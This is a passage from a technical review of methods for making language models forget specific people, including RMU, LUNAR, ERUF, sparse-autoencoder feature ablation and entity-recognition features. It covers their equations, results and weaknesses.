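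Removing several people in turn caused damage that doesn't show in the averages. Han and colleagues removed five people from one model and stress that the earlier removals held, but their results also show that removing one person can lower the scores of people not yet removed. Deleting Bruce Lee lowered the score for Jackie Chan from 0.79 to 0.57, which is perhaps understandable for two martial arts actors. But deleting Jackie Chan then lowered the score for the next person on the list, Warren, from 0.76 to 0.26. A company handling many removal requests would need to know how far this damage spreads, and five people are too few to tell.

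CAE changes the weights that build the person representation, but its loss rewards a refusal. It could succeed by adding a strong "unknown" signal at the name and leaving the facts in place, as *One Mask to Rule Them All* reports for ROME and MEMIT. Like those methods, it does not change each MLP layer's input weights, so the neurons that respond to the name stay in place. Suslik and colleagues argue that knowledge of a concept is spread over both input and output weights, and they edit both, changing fewer than 5 percent of the MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Han's team did not test whether retraining its edited models on some of a person's facts brought back the others, or train probes to look for those facts.

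## Suppressing an activation direction computed for one person

ROME, MEMIT and CAE choose a new vector for a name and then solve for the weights that produce it. Other methods use a direction in the model's activations, and either push the activations along it or remove their component along it. The earliest used a random direction. More recent ones compute the direction from the model's activity, in one case separately for each person.

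### RMU pushes activations towards noise

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a way to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking. It trains the model on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2,$$

where $h_\theta(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in one chosen layer and $h_0(t)$ is the activation of the original model at the same place. The vector $u$ is random, has length 1 and stays fixed throughout training, and the constant $c$ sets how long the target vector is. The first term pulls the activation at every token of the forget text towards the same meaningless point. The second holds activations on the retain text where they were. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change.

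In Zephyr 7B, RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Accuracy on a broad general-knowledge exam fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. The losses were concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous material, with large drops in introductory virology and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues found that linear probes could barely recover the hazardous knowledge, but noted that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it. Deeb and Roger's relearning results, in which retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, support the view that the knowledge was mostly obscured.

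Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that RMU works because later layers cannot process the unusually large activations. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) show theoretically that RMU lowers the model's confidence in each token it generates, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also find that RMU is less effective in middle and later layers, and propose an adaptive version that works in most layers.

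The target direction can be arbitrary, but it must stay fixed throughout training. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a close relative of RMU that adds a vector to the original activations. With one fixed random vector, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4 to 26.5 percent. When they drew a new vector at every training step, the updates cancelled out and accuracy was still 53.1 percent. To use RMU on a person, an engineer would supply passages about them as the forget set. The direction would contain no information about that person, so only the text in the forget and retain sets would distinguish them from other people.

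### LUNAR redirects activations towards an inability to answer

A model that produces nonsense about one person is awkward to deploy, and the nonsense may reveal that someone has removed something. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, replace the random target with one the model already associates with declining to answer. They compute

$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{ref}}}a(x)-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}a(x),$$

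where $a(x)$ is the activation on prompt $x$, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is a set of reference prompts that the model declines. These can be harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a country with a nonsense name. Training then moves each forget activation from $a$ to $a+r$ and keeps the retain activations in place.

LUNAR usually changes only the second matrix of one MLP layer, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits. The matrix's inputs stay fixed, so the best new weights have an exact least-squares solution, but Shen and colleagues train by gradient descent because the exact solution takes a lot of computation. They choose the layer that makes the model's responses most similar to a statement that it lacks the information and least similar to a complaint that the question is dangerous.

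They combine forgetting and retention into a deviation score, where lower is better:

$$\mathrm{DS}=100\sqrt{R_{\text{forget}}^2+(1-R_{\text{retain}})^2}.$$

Here $R$ measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's response. On made-up contracts, LUNAR scored 7.8 with Llama 2 7B, against 22.8 for the next best method, a form of refusal training. On TOFU's invented authors, the same two methods scored 14.9 and 15.2. The measure is somewhat unfair to LUNAR on TOFU, because LUNAR's refusals repeat words from the question that also appear in TOFU's long answers. With Gemma 7B, the gap on TOFU was wider, at 13.1 against 20.2.

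Shen and colleagues also tried to undo the change. Subtracting $r$ from the edited activations, skipping the edited layers, and storing the weights at lower precision each recovered little. The highest overlap with the forgotten answers after any of these attacks was 0.167. They did not run a relearning test.

The internal change that LUNAR specifies leads the model to refuse. Any facts that earlier layers had already added to the person representation would remain there. Steering towards refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Dang, Nguyen and colleagues used a refusal direction as the target for hazardous text, Llama 3 8B went from refusing 3.8 percent of harmless requests to refusing all of them, while its general knowledge score fell by only 1.3 points. LUNAR may avoid this because it uses different prompts and trains fewer weights, but a knowledge exam alone would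 not detect the problem.

*Nullify* (2026) computes a similar direction without reference prompts. It runs each forget question twice, once with the memorised answer and once with an abstention, and takes the difference between the average activations. It then steers the model with that direction and needs no training. The direction distinguishes answering from abstaining, so it needn't contain anything specific to the person.

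Averages over a forget set also become less informative as the set grows. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, points out that the average activation over many identities approaches the average over everyone. Steering away from that average then has no clear target. Computing one direction per person avoids this problem.

### ERUF computes a direction for each person

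Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*. Their method, the Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF), was called the Knowledge Immunization Framework in the paper's first version. They first turn 604 facts about 11 musical acts, including Taylor Swift, Beyoncé and the band Queen, into 5,824 prompts. Some prompts ask for a fact directly, and others ask the model to confirm a false claim.

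For each person, they record the activations in the MLP layers and average them over all the tokens of a prompt. The person's direction is

$$d=\operatorname{mean}(\text{prompts about the person})-\operatorname{mean}(\text{prompts about others}),$$

scaled to length 1. A small module, which they call a capsule, then reduces the part of an activation $h$ that lies along $d$:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,g\,(h\cdot d)\,d.$$

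The factor $\alpha$ starts at −1, which removes that part completely when the gate $g$ is fully open.

Suppose activations have only two entries, and the direction for Taylor Swift is $d=(1,0)$. An activation of $(5,2)$ has 5 units along that direction. With $\alpha=-1$ and $g=1$, the capsule subtracts all 5 and returns $(0,2)$. With $g=0.5$ it returns $(2.5,2)$. The second entry stays at 2 in both cases.

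The gate keeps the capsule from acting on unrelated text. It depends on how unusual the activation's component along $d$ is, measured in standard deviations $z$ from its normal level:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1.6(z-3)}}.$$

At $z=1$ the gate is about 4 percent open, at $z=3$ it is half open, and at $z=5$ it is 96 percent open.

As with the narrow edit to an extraction head, the damage to the model's knowledge of other people depends on how much their representations overlap with the target's. If Swift's direction partly represents pop music, the capsule will remove that part from the representations of other singers too. The overlap also depends on the comparison prompts used to find the direction. The paper's first version compared real prompts with random noise, so the direction could reflect features that all prompts about musicians share.

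Even with real comparison text, a difference of averages keeps components common to the forget and retain text, so steering along it also disturbs fluency, as *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) notes. Suppose the average activation is $(4,0)$ on retained text and $(5,2)$ on text about Swift. Their difference is $(1,2)$, which still points partly along the retained average. Removing the part of Swift's average that lies along the retained one leaves $(0,2)$. In that paper's experiments, this method was more stable than taking the difference for every model and forget set.

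### From a capsule to a change in the weights

A capsule acts only while the model runs. To make the change permanent, Mahmood and colleagues use the capsule to produce training data. Whenever a question triggers a capsule, they save the question, the refusal from the model with the capsule, and the factual answer from the original model. They then train a LoRA adapter, a small update added to some of the weight matrices, on these examples and remove the capsule.

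The loss trains the adapter to make the refusal more likely relative to the factual answer. It also lowers the probability of the words in the factual answer and of the person's name within the refusal. Two more terms limit changes to the model's predictions on harmless prompts and to weights that matter for other abilities.

On Llama 8B, the name appeared in 1.10 percent of outputs after training. EL10, which measures how much probability the model gives to the name in the first steps of its output, fell to 5.2 percent of its original value. Other models did much worse. EL10 rose elevenfold on Qwen 8B, and the 3B DeepSeek model still named the person in 45.6 percent of cases.

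These figures are from the May 2026 version. The first version of the paper reported better suppression for some models, but it shows the same uneven pattern across nine of them:

| Model | Outputs naming the person | EL10 relative to original | Classification in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.00% | 0.020 | True erasure |
| Llama 8B | 0.00% | 0.066 | True erasure |
| Mistral 3B | 0.00% | 0.064 | True erasure |
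| Qwen 14B | 0.00% | 0.038 | True erasure |
| Qwen 8B | 3.33% | 11.03 | Obfuscation |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.00% | 6.19 | Obfuscation |
| Llama 3B | 0.00% | 3.06 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 3B | 6.67% | 0.028 | Instability |
| DeepSeek 3B | 13.33% | 33.20 | Instability |

The percentages in the second column are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 prompts per model. Mahmood and colleagues say the failures occur because reasoning models such as Qwen and DeepSeek spread knowledge across entangled chains of thought, while standard models keep it in more separable places. This doesn't explain why Llama 3B, a standard model, also fails. Mahmood and colleagues ran each model only once in that version, so some of the apparent effect of size and family could be chance.

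ERUF changed accuracy by less than one point on six of eight standard tests of general ability, but lowered it by 4.5 points on a reading comprehension test and 3.9 points on a test of social reasoning.

On TOFU, the first version's forget-quality score was 0.99 after removing 20 authors, compared with 0.45 for SimNPO (a refinement of NPO) and 0.29 for NPO. The model remained as useful as one trained without those authors. This is a good result, but all three scores are p-values well above the 0.05 threshold, so 0.99 does not mean that ERUF forgot twice as much as SimNPO. ERUF also reduces recovery of a person from prompts that leave out the name, but does not eliminate it.

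### Evidence against internal removal

Mahmood and colleagues classify a result as true erasure when the model rarely names the person and EL10 is below its original value. They calculate EL10 from output probabilities, though they treat it as evidence of what remains inside the model. A model that kept every fact about Taylor Swift and had only learned not to begin an answer with her name would have a low EL10. One of the training penalties directly lowers the probability of the name's tokens, which is very close to what EL10 measures. When they left out that penalty on Llama 8B, EL10 was 0.275 instead of 0.066.

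EL10 values are also very small. Before unlearning, one model named Muhammad Ali in 83 percent of its outputs, yet his EL10 was about 0.00004. After a first round of unlearning, the model no longer named him at all, but his EL10 had risen to 0.0002. Even a fivefold change in such a small value is weak evidence of whether the model still retains information about him.

The permanent step is output-level unlearning, because no term in the loss refers to the direction $d$ or requires the activations along it to shrink. The capsule affects the final weights only through the refusals it helps produce, and an engineer could write similar ones by hand. A useful control would train the same adapter on hand-written refusals. If that adapter did just as well, the person's direction would have contributed nothing to the permanent result.

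The adapter also changes only three of the matrices in the attention layers and leaves the MLP weights as they were, so the neurons that look up facts about a person are unchanged. Changes to early attention could still disrupt how the model joins the parts of a name, but that would block access to the facts without removing them.

The location of the directions raises another doubt, because Mahmood and colleagues report the clearest separation between the person and the comparison prompts in middle and late layers, where suppression comes too late to prevent enrichment. Their detailed results for one person differ from that summary: layer 2 separates the prompts as well as layers 27 to 29 do, and only layers 0 and 1 do badly. But good separation is easy to achieve when one set of prompts contains the person's name. It shows that the model represents who the prompt is about, not where the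 facts are located. The directions are also averages over whole prompts, so they do not isolate the person representation.

If suppressing a direction computed for one person made a model forget them, that would not prove the direction represents what the model knew about them either. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B to remove a direction for truthfulness from its activations on hazardous text. Accuracy on questions about hazardous biology and hacking fell from 54.4 to 32.9 percent, though truthfulness has no special connection with either subject. Accuracy on general knowledge questions also fell, by 6.4 points. Removing a random direction lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions only to 50.2 percent. So a direction may need to be important to the model for its removal to cause forgetting, but it needn't represent the forgotten knowledge.

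ERUF's internal effects are modest by more direct measurements. Activations on prompts about the forgotten people moved by a cosine distance of only 0.0425, where 0 means no change in direction. A score for how separable the person is inside the model typically fell from about 0.82 to between 0.60 and 0.67, which left much of the signal in place. In the run where separability fell furthest, to 0.47, EL10 rose to almost 15 times its original value. The two should have fallen together if they measured the same internal trace.

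The comparison with LUNAR doesn't help much, because LUNAR did not move the activations at all in these experiments. LUNAR works by moving activations, so the baseline probably failed to train properly.

ERUF's directions may not be specific to one person. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that the method also suppresses related musicians. In another experiment, they first removed five people, including Barack Obama, Beyoncé and Stephen Hawking, and planned to remove Angelina Jolie in a second round. Their per-person results show that the share of outputs naming Jolie had already fallen from 83 to 33 percent before the second round.

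## Switching off a person's sparse autoencoder features

Using ERUF's single direction to suppress a person can also suppress related people. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an engineer can be more selective by switching off only the few features that respond to that person. This works only if the SAE has features specific to the person, which ordinary SAEs often lack.

### Scoring and removing features

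The engineer runs text about the person through the model and the SAE, does the same with other text, and compares how active each feature is. A simple score for feature $q$ is

$$s_q=\frac{\text{mean activity on text about the person}}{\text{mean activity on other text}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is again a tiny constant. A feature with averages of 6 and 0.5 scores 12. One with averages of 9 and 6 scores only 1.5, although it is more active on text about the person. The other text should include other well-known people, because otherwise the highest scores may go to features shared by all known entities.

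Suppose a chosen feature has activity $z_q$ at some token, and its direction is $d_q$. The engineer can change the activation $h$ in three ways:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{set the feature to zero:}\quad & h'=h-z_q d_q\\ \text{clamp it to } -c:\quad & h'=h-(z_q+c)\,d_q\\ \text{subtract it with strength } \alpha:\quad & h'=h-\alpha z_q d_q\end{aligned}$$

With $h=(5,2)$, $z_q=5$ and $d_q=(0.6,0.8)$, setting the feature to zero gives $(2,-2)$, clamping it to −10 gives $(-4,-10)$, and subtracting it with $\alpha=2$ gives $(-1,-6)$. Subtraction with $\alpha=1$ is the same as setting the feature to zero, and a larger $\alpha$ goes past zero and pushes the activation in the opposite direction. Subtraction changes nothing where the feature is inactive, but a clamp must be restricted to tokens where the feature is active, or it would shift the activation at every token in the text.

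All three formulas edit the original activation. To remove topics from Gemma 2 9B, Zhou, Patil and colleagues instead edit the feature and then replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction (*LLM Neurosurgeon*), but every replacement adds the SAE's reconstruction error. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) found that this error harmed performance on retained text and Wikipedia before they had removed any feature.

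### Early results with ordinary SAEs

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. Setting feature activations to zero was ineffective, so they scaled them to negative values. Changing a single biology feature this way could make the model fail some biology questions with little effect on other subjects. Removing several topics required changing many features at once, which caused side effects as large as those of RMU, a fine-tuning method, or larger. They concluded that either sparse autoencoders or the methods of intervening on them would have to improve to match fine-tuning.

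The need for negative values suggests that the features did not contain all the relevant knowledge. If they had, setting them to zero would have been enough. Other features, or the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, may have supplied the rest. Reversing an entity cell raises the same doubt about whether the cell contains all the relevant knowledge.

Setting features to zero can make a model less likely to recall ordinary facts. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) zeroed the single most active feature in Gemma 2 models and lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60 percent. But they chose features that were highly active on the prompt, without requiring them to be less active on other prompts. Such a feature might represent the kind of question more than the person, and removing it would then affect the same question about everyone.

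The closest case to removing a single person with an ordinary SAE is a small experiment on Harry Potter in Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4 graded the model's completions from 0 to 1 for familiarity with the books. Removing one Harry Potter feature lowered the score from 0.177 to between 0.008 and 0.012, whether the feature was in layer 3, layer 20 or the last layer.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model showed little familiarity to begin with, and its average error on web text rose from 2.44 to between 2.77 and 2.93, which is a lot of damage from switching off one narrow feature. If the experiment ran the model on the SAE's reconstructions, reconstruction error could account for some of both effects. The layer 3 feature also illustrates the problem of overlap. It was automatically labelled as a feature for Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, so switching it off to remove the fictional Harry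 might also remove knowledge of the prince.

### Why ordinary SAEs lack features for one author

Zehavi and colleagues trace the problem to the way SAEs learn. Suppose an activation is a sum of parts, each representing one concept. Let $E_j$ be the energy of part $j$, meaning its average squared length, and let $C_j$ be the share of that energy that the SAE reproduces. If the parts are uncorrelated and the SAE's errors on them are too, the reconstruction loss is

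$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j).$$

Reconstructing a part better lowers the loss in proportion to that part's energy. If the background has 329 units of energy and an author has 1, reproducing another 1 percent of the background lowers the loss by 3.29, while reproducing the author perfectly lowers it by only 1. Training will therefore tend to devote features to language, format and common topics, and to blend the author into broader features.

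The figure of 329 comes from a measurement on Qwen 2.5 1.5B with TOFU's invented authors. Zehavi and colleagues found the three directions in which activations on the background text (retained authors and Wikipedia) varied most. They removed those directions from the activations on the forgotten authors, then measured the three largest directions in what remained. The energy was 3,787,695 for the background and 11,517 for the forgotten authors, a ratio of 329.

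The method removes the shared part before measuring, so the 329-fold ratio compares the background with roughly what an engineer needs to isolate. It does not mean that text about an author has 329 times less energy overall. The ratio also covers all the forgotten authors together, not one at a time.

### Training features to single out one author

Zehavi and colleagues' method, SCALPEL, trains a new SAE with an added contrastive loss. They first rewrite the facts about each author to be forgotten in many forms, including biographies, paraphrases, multi-step questions and adversarial instructions, and translate them into French, Spanish or German and back. The names, dates and titles stay the same, so a feature active on every version probably reflects the author rather than the wording.

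The contrastive loss compares the feature activity at different tokens. For token $i$, let $P$ be the other tokens from text about the same author and $N$ be tokens from retained authors or Wikipedia. The loss is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in P}e^{\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in P}e^{\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/\tau}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/\tau}},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. Suppose $\tau=0.5$ and there is one token of each kind. If token $i$ has a similarity of 0.9 to both, the loss is about 0.69. If its similarity to the retained author's token falls to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.18. Training therefore makes the author's tokens share features that are inactive on other text.

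SCALPEL also divides the features into two blocks, one for what all the text has in common and one for what distinguishes the authors the model should forget. The engineer may remove features only from the second block.

To choose them, Zehavi and colleagues use the ratio $s_q$ from above, but multiply each feature's activity by the length of its direction, so that the score reflects how far the feature actually moves the activation. They keep every feature above a threshold and subtract its contribution:

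$$h'=h-\alpha\sum_{q\in S}z_q d_q,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen features for all the forgotten authors. (They standardise the activations before the SAE reads them and convert the result back.) The model doesn't need to be told which author a question is about, because features that are inactive contribute nothing to the sum.

A high score limits the average damage to other text. If a feature scores 25, subtracting it moves activations on other text, on average, about a twenty-fifth as far as it moves activations on text about the author. But the effect on text about one similar author could still be large, and even a small movement could change an answer.

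### SCALPEL on invented authors

The contrastive loss produced much more specific features. In Qwen, the five best features for each author scored an average of 1.9 with an ordinary SAE, 4.0 with the contrastive loss alone, and 24.5 with SCALPEL's two blocks.

Zehavi and colleagues then compared SCALPEL with RMU and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. In their final results, which they report as curves, SCALPEL performs far better than the ordinary SAE and is competitive with the two training methods. The scores they used to tune each method show the same pattern. Each score is the average probability of correct answers on retained and held-out questions minus the probability on forgotten ones, so higher is better.

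| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| SAE with contrastive loss | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| SCALPEL | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The contrastive loss accounts for nearly all the improvement over an ordinary SAE. The two-block design made features about six times more specific in Qwen but did not raise this score. More specific features may not help beyond a certain point, at least on TOFU.

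SCALPEL shows that features can single out facts about one person well enough to match methods that retrain the model. The best scores are too close to show that switching off features removes those facts more cleanly. The people in the test are also invented authors whom the model had only recently been taught about, which may make them easier to separate than real people.

Some of the features may not be specific to one author. Several forgotten authors share features, and the loss does not reward separating them, because it contrasts each one only with retained authors and Wikipedia. A shared feature might represent something the forgotten authors have in common. Zehavi and colleagues acknowledge that removing it for one author could affect another. Another drawback is that new requests require either retraining the SAE or running a second one alongside it.

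SCALPEL changes activations in the fourth layer from the end, long after the early MLP layers have added facts to the person representation. It also leaves the weights unchanged. Zehavi and colleagues suggest using the features to guide permanent edits.

### Using features to change the weights

Other researchers had already used SAE features to guide permanent changes to models, though mostly to remove topics. One exception is FeatureErase, from Chen and colleagues, who taught Gemma 2 models 1,500 made-up private facts about named people, such as social security numbers, and then tried to remove those facts. FeatureErase identifies the MLP neurons that correspond to each relevant feature and sets selected output weights of those neurons to zero.

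After this edit, the model failed to give the private detail about 70 to 80 percent of the time, even when the question was reworded. Removing whole neurons worked much less well on reworded questions, where the model failed only 20 to 25 percent of the time. It also did more damage, as the model then answered only about 20 percent of unrelated questions correctly, compared with 60 to 65 percent after FeatureErase. The result supports using features rather than neurons to guide removal, but the model had only recently been taught the facts, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether it could relearn them.

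Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, train the model itself to keep chosen features inactive. They select features that are active on more tokens of the target text than of the retain text, and much more strongly. Then they train a LoRA adapter with a loss that is, in simplified form,

$$\mathcal{L}=a\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[z_q]+b\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2+c\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fluency}}\lVert h-h_0\rVert^2,$$

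where $h_0$ is the original model's activation and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. The first term lowers the features' activity on the target text. The second preserves activations on the retain text, and the third does the same for a few harmless sentences about the topic so that the model stays fluent.

In Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 68.3 to 30.9 percent, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8 to 74.1 percent. RMU did worse on both measures, leaving accuracy at 34.5 and 67.8 percent. CRISP's advantage was less consistent for Harry Potter knowledge. It removed more than RMU in both models tested, but it left Llama with less fluent text and a lower overall score than RMU did (53.8 against 58.0).

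CRISP's loss has no term for information that the SAE does not detect, so the model could satisfy it by carrying the same knowledge in other directions. Ashuach and colleagues leave resistance to attacks for future work. The features they suppressed were also not all specific to the target topic. In Gemma, one feature that they suppressed as hazardous biology had a label about flowers, though it was also active on text about viruses replicating.

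SSPU, from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, is closer to RMU. It collects the directions of the features most active on the forget text, which span a relevant subspace, and of the features least active on it, which span an irrelevant one. RMU pushes activations towards any random vector, but SSPU uses a random vector from the irrelevant subspace. It also penalises changes to the weights $p$ that fall outside the relevant subspace:

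$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\sum_p\big\lVert (I-UU^{\top})(p-p_0)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $p_0$ is the original weight and the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions that span the relevant subspace. The names promise more separation than the method guarantees, because nothing makes the two subspaces perpendicular to each other.

Wang and colleagues tested SSPU only on hacking questions, in Gemma 2 2B. SSPU lowered accuracy on them by 3.22 percent more than RMU did. Under jailbreak prompts, its accuracy on the hazardous questions was only 2.83 percent lower than RMU's, but 13.59 percent lower than when features were suppressed at run time without changing the weights.

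An experiment that preceded SSPU suppressed features in six layers. Accuracy on the hacking questions fell most when features were suppressed at layer 3, and less in deeper layers. This fits the idea that knowledge is best removed in early layers, but changing an early layer can also disrupt everything after it, and the experiment did not measure side effects.

### Editing neurons through their features

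The strongest evidence on relearning comes from *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025). Its method, PISCES, uses an SAE trained on an MLP layer's outputs to split each neuron's output vector into features. This works because the layer's outputs are weighted sums of those vectors.

To remove Harry Potter with PISCES, researchers look for features whose vocabulary projection contains words such as "Hogwarts" and "Weasley", and check them by hand. They then find the neurons whose output vectors contain those features most strongly. In each of these vectors, PISCES replaces the feature's value with a negative value, converts the result back into an ordinary vector and writes it into the model. This requires no training, and the neuron keeps its other features, apart from small reconstruction errors.

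The experiments removed 11 concepts one at a time, including golf, uranium and ancient Rome. None of them was a person. The relearning test retrained the model on text about the removed concept, after filtering out sentences that might contain the answers. The table gives each result as a percentage of the original model's score.

| Method and model | Questions about the concept | Questions about similar subjects | Questions about the concept after retraining |
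|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Gemma 2 2B | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 |
| RMU, Gemma 2 2B | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 |
| PISCES, Gemma 2 2B | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| RMU, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES, Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

In Llama, PISCES and RMU score almost the same in the first two columns. The difference appears only after retraining, when RMU's model recovers nearly all of the lost knowledge and PISCES's model recovers about two thirds. Even for Harry Potter, one of PISCES's better cases in Gemma, retraining raised accuracy from 4.5 to 31.8 percent of its original level.

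PISCES depends on finding features that match the concept. For uranium, the SAE had features only for nuclear matters in general, and the model kept 36.8 percent of its original accuracy. This would be a serious problem when the target is a person. The SAE that Wang and colleagues used has about 16,000 features in a layer, which leaves room for very few individuals, and the loss formula above suggests that ordinary training will favour broader concepts. A private person would probably need features trained specifically for them, as in SCALPEL.

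PISCES also relies on vocabulary projection, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues note is weak in early layers. The method might therefore miss the features that matter most for a person. The edited model can also give misleading answers, such as "Lionel" instead of "Lucius" when asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father. A confident false answer like this would be worse if it were about a real person.

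### When a model understands what it no longer produces

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Gemma 3, concludes that removing SAE features changes what a model tends to write but not the knowledge stored in it. Removing a single feature for French stopped the model from producing French, but it could still understand the language, and its general reasoning was unaffected.

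This may not carry over to facts about a person. A model can represent the meaning of a sentence separately from the language it will answer in, so a French feature may mostly control the choice of language. But the model has to look up the same information to state where Marie Curie was born as to recognise that a sentence gives the wrong birthplace. If the engineer removes that information at the tokens of her name before later layers can use it, both abilities should suffer.

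The results on topics also don't match the French pattern. CRISP brought accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions close to chance, although those questions only require the model to recognise the right answer. Ordinary biology was almost unaffected, which suggests that the training didn't disrupt the model's handling of the whole subject.

For facts about people, the effect of an edit probably depends on its layer. Guo and colleagues' edited models could stop naming an athlete's sport and still pick it in multiple-choice questions, though they picked it much less often when the edit was in the lookup layers. A late filter such as SCALPEL's could similarly stop a model from naming an author but not from picking the author in a multiple-choice question. By the fourth layer from the end, the model may already have compared the options and represented the answer as a letter, leaving no author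 feature to subtract.

A direct test would be to remove a person's features and then ask the model whether statements about that person are true or false, or which of two people was born first. FeatureErase's reworded questions are not a direct test because they still require the model to produce the missing detail.

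## Making the model treat a known person as unknown

Ordinary SAEs rarely contain features for a private individual, but they contain features that indicate whether a model has any information about an entity. These recognition features suggest that an engineer could remove someone by making the model process their name as if it belonged to an unknown person, without having to find everything the model stores about them.

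### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found recognition features in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked each model for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Some labels are wrong, since a model can correctly guess a few facts about an unfamiliar player.

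They then applied an SAE to the vector at the last token of each name and compared how often each feature was active:

$$s_q=f_q^{\text{known}}-f_q^{\text{unknown}},$$

where the two terms are the fractions of known and unknown entities for which feature $q$ is active. A feature that is active for 80 percent of known entities and 10 percent of unknown ones scores 0.7. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for features that mark unknown entities.

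In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rise until about layer 9 of 26 and then level off. Features in early layers tend to work for only some entity types, while those in the middle layers work for all four. To find the most general features, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. The known feature is active on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown feature is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same features distinguish the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

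### Steering the model towards refusal

To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction $d$ to the residual stream of the chat models:

$$h'=h+\alpha d.$$

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction, with $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the vector $h$. Adding the unknown feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions, and in one example the model declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise decline to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

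The near-total refusal has limited relevance to removal because all 100 questions were about entities the model did not know, and it already refused some of them without steering. Removing a person requires making the model refuse questions about someone it does know.

Steering also affects extraction heads. Two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, normally pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown feature at the last token of a known name reduced their attention to it, and adding the known feature increased it. Adding the unknown feature could therefore leave a person's facts in the person representation while reducing how much the extraction heads read from it.

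### A default refusal that known names inhibit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), part of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it guessed pickleball.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. A second group of features, for unknown names, strengthens the first and also seems to be active by default when a name appears. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit both groups, so the model answers "Basketball".

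Most of the Anthropic researchers' interventions supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of an answer. But activating the unknown-name features, the intervention most like removing a person, did not alone make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

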